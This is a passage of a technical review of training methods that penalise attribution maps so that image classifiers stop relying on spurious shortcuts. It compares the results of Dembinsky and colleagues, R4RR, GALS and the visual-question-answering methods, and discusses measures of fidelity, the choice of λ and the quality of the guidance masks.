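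The improvement was also clearest in the maps most closely related to the one in the loss. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which average gradients over several versions of the picture, improved much as plain input gradients did. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which cover parts of the picture and record the output, improved by a smaller amount, and less consistently. These three methods come closer to measuring what the network relies on, so the pattern suggests the penalties changed the gradients more than they changed what the network used.

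Dembinsky and colleagues then measured foreground preference, which is accuracy on garments alone minus accuracy on shortcuts alone. Ordinary networks relied mainly on the coloured square at all three strengths, but they relied on the background or colour cast mainly at the highest strength. Sufficiency shifted the preference towards the garment most reliably, especially for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. Invariance and Alignment had smaller and less consistent effects. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on shortcuts alone, but often lowered accuracy on garments too.

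This test somewhat favours Sufficiency, because the pictures of garments alone have the same plain background, in the dataset's mean colour, as the copies that Sufficiency adds to training. A network could learn to name garments on plain backgrounds and still use the shortcut in complete pictures. The gain on complete pictures with a random shortcut is better evidence that the rule changed.

### When better behaviour comes with lower fidelity

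The last measurement was fidelity. It involves deleting pixels in steps of 5%, once from the highest attribution down and once from the lowest up, and noting whether the network keeps its original answer. Let $T_i$ be 1 if it does after step *i* of the first sequence and 0 if it doesn't, and let $B_i$ be the same for the second. With *n* steps, the score is

$$
\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(B_i-T_i),\qquad w_i=\Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3.
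$$

If the map is faithful, the answer should change early in the first sequence and late in the second. The weights $w_i$ make the early steps count most.

The fidelity scores did not rise and fall with accuracy or plausibility. When backgrounds matched the garment 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved the ResNet's accuracy and its foreground preference, but fidelity fell for all six kinds of map. When the coloured square matched the garment equally often, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, preference and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the maps towards the garment more than it shifted the network's behaviour.

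The score itself may provide another explanation, because it can be lower when a network uses a larger and more sensible region. Suppose one network relies on a square that covers less than 5% of the picture, another relies on the whole garment, and both have maps that show this perfectly. The first network's answer changes at the first step, and with 20 steps it scores 5.5. The second network's answer doesn't change until the third step, because part of a shirt is enough to recognise it, so the first two steps add nothing to its score, which is 3.7.

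The original network's map can be very faithful because it highlights the square the network relies on. A map with high fidelity describes the network's rule well, even if the rule is bad.

The choice of λ probably makes the gains in accuracy look too large. In the main analysis, Dembinsky and colleagues chose whichever of five values gave the highest accuracy on the test pictures with a random shortcut, then reported accuracy on the same pictures, although the appendix describes tuning on the validation set. Choosing λ on the test pictures favours every objective, and a developer who doesn't know the shortcut couldn't do it. Even with this advantage, the attribution penalties raised accuracy by no more than 1.6 points on average.

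### Why other experiments found larger gains

Several earlier results are much more favourable. R4RR more than doubled worst-group accuracy on the 100% version of Waterbirds. Elisha and colleagues found gains with CFT on classes for which it had no masks. Petryk and colleagues could make GALS rely more often on the bird or on the landscape by changing the text they gave it.

Part of the difference comes from the strength of the shortcut. In the 100% version of Waterbirds, no training picture contradicts the shortcut from the background. About 1,000 do in Dembinsky and colleagues' strongest setting, and about 10,000 in their weakest. Ordinary training can use these pictures to reduce reliance on the shortcut, which leaves less to correct, and the averages include the weak settings. But the strength of the shortcut can't explain why Sufficiency gained three times as much as the attribution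 penalties from the same pictures.

The results also depend on whether the shortcut occupies its own pixels. Sufficiency worked best on squares and backgrounds, which disappear when only the garment is left. A colour cast also tints the garment, so it remains in a garment-only copy. Invariance and Alignment were more competitive on colour casts, though their gains remained small. Sufficiency may have the same limit on the X-ray collections, whereas the birds in Waterbirds can be cut out completely.

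The type of attribution matters because a network can lower each penalty in different ways. Invariance, like the energy loss, uses a share of the attribution, so a network can lower the penalty by raising the garment's gradients while responding to the shortcut as strongly as before. R4RR's penalty on a class activation map can shift the last layer's weights directly. Such a map also misses some of what influences the network, but on Waterbirds the network's answers do improve.

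The timing of the penalties may also matter. Dembinsky and colleagues applied theirs from the start, while R4RR first learns to classify and did far worse on Waterbirds without this delay. But starting late is not enough. Shrestha and colleagues applied HINT and SCR to models that had already trained for 40 epochs, and random regions still worked as well as relevant ones.

Few of the favourable experiments include meaningless masks. When Friedrich and colleagues used arbitrary masks on Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty produced only about a sixth of its usual gain, which is good evidence that the right masks mattered there. Yang damaged at most 15% of R4RR's maps, so it is unknown how much of R4RR's gain would remain if all of them were meaningless.

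### Weak penalties, poor maps and poor guidance

Defenders of these methods can reply that the negative experiments tested weak penalties and poor attributions, not the idea of correcting explanations.

The complaint about weak penalties applies best to Viviano and colleagues' results for the 2017 method. They searched λ values from 0.0001 to 10, and the search chose the lowest on both medical tasks with a shortcut, so those results give little evidence about a strong penalty. For GALS, the supplement by Petryk (2022) describes a search from 1,000 to 100,000, although the two losses have different scales. In a follow-up, Viviano and colleagues set λ to 1 for every method and used validation data with the same shortcut as the training data.

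| Training, with λ set to 1 where it applies | Heart, validation AUC | Heart, test AUC | Pneumonia, validation AUC | Pneumonia, test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| GradMask | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| ActDiff | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Scrambled pictures only | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The 2017 penalty did not help at this setting either, and the validation scores don't reveal the failure. Viviano and colleagues therefore recommend validating on data from a different environment, such as another hospital, which doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is.

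The complaint that the penalty was too weak is less convincing against Dembinsky and colleagues. Their penalty was weak by the 2017 advice to make the two loss terms about equal. λ never exceeded 1, and the Invariance loss was sometimes up to 100 times smaller than the cross-entropy, especially for the transformer. But even small values of λ changed the maps, and larger ones added little. The penalty changed the maps without changing the answers much, and a stronger one may not fix that.

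The complaint about poor attributions has better support. In Ghitu and colleagues' experiments, at least one version of R4, which penalises steep gradients at and near each picture, beat the 2017 penalty on every dataset. Simply averaging the gradients over noisy copies did not reliably beat the 2017 penalty, and on the plant dataset it lowered worst-group accuracy from 64.8% to 61.9%. However, R4 also limits how much the output can change near each picture, so its success supports constraining behaviour at least as much as constraining explanations.

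Ying and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They tried several kinds of attribution in training, including ones that hide regions of the input and measure the effect on the output. Plain input gradients gave the best accuracy. However, they gave each method roughly the same amount of compute, which may have forced the more computationally demanding methods to use crude approximations.

Poor guidance can also make a sound method look ineffective. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) examined the object detectors that supply the visual input in many of these experiments. Only 30% of its GQA training questions had input containing everything needed to answer them. If the detector had mistaken a cow for something else, the model was trained to rely on the wrong object. Marking regions by position alone also selected an average of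 5.4 objects per question, although only 2.6 were relevant.

Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training input and marked only objects with the right content. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training on the same kind of input. The test questions have changed answer frequencies and come with complete visual information.

| Method | Standard guidance | Corrected guidance |
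|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +6.3 |
| Attention alignment | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| HINT | −1.1 | +1.6 |

Some of this depends on marking the right objects. VisFIS reached 66.4% instead of 68.8% when the input was corrected but regions were marked by position. On VQA-HAT, where the annotations are sparser and the questions need more common sense, the corrections did not consistently help. Poor guidance explains some of the disappointing results in visual question answering, but not those of Dembinsky and colleagues, whose masks were exact.

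Their benchmark could also test the rest of the reply. The test would use a neighbourhood penalty like R4's, or a class activation map constrained only after the network has learned to classify, and a second run would use masks from other pictures. Dembinsky and colleagues themselves propose training networks to produce deliberately uninformative maps, to see how much an explanation can change while the answers stay the same.
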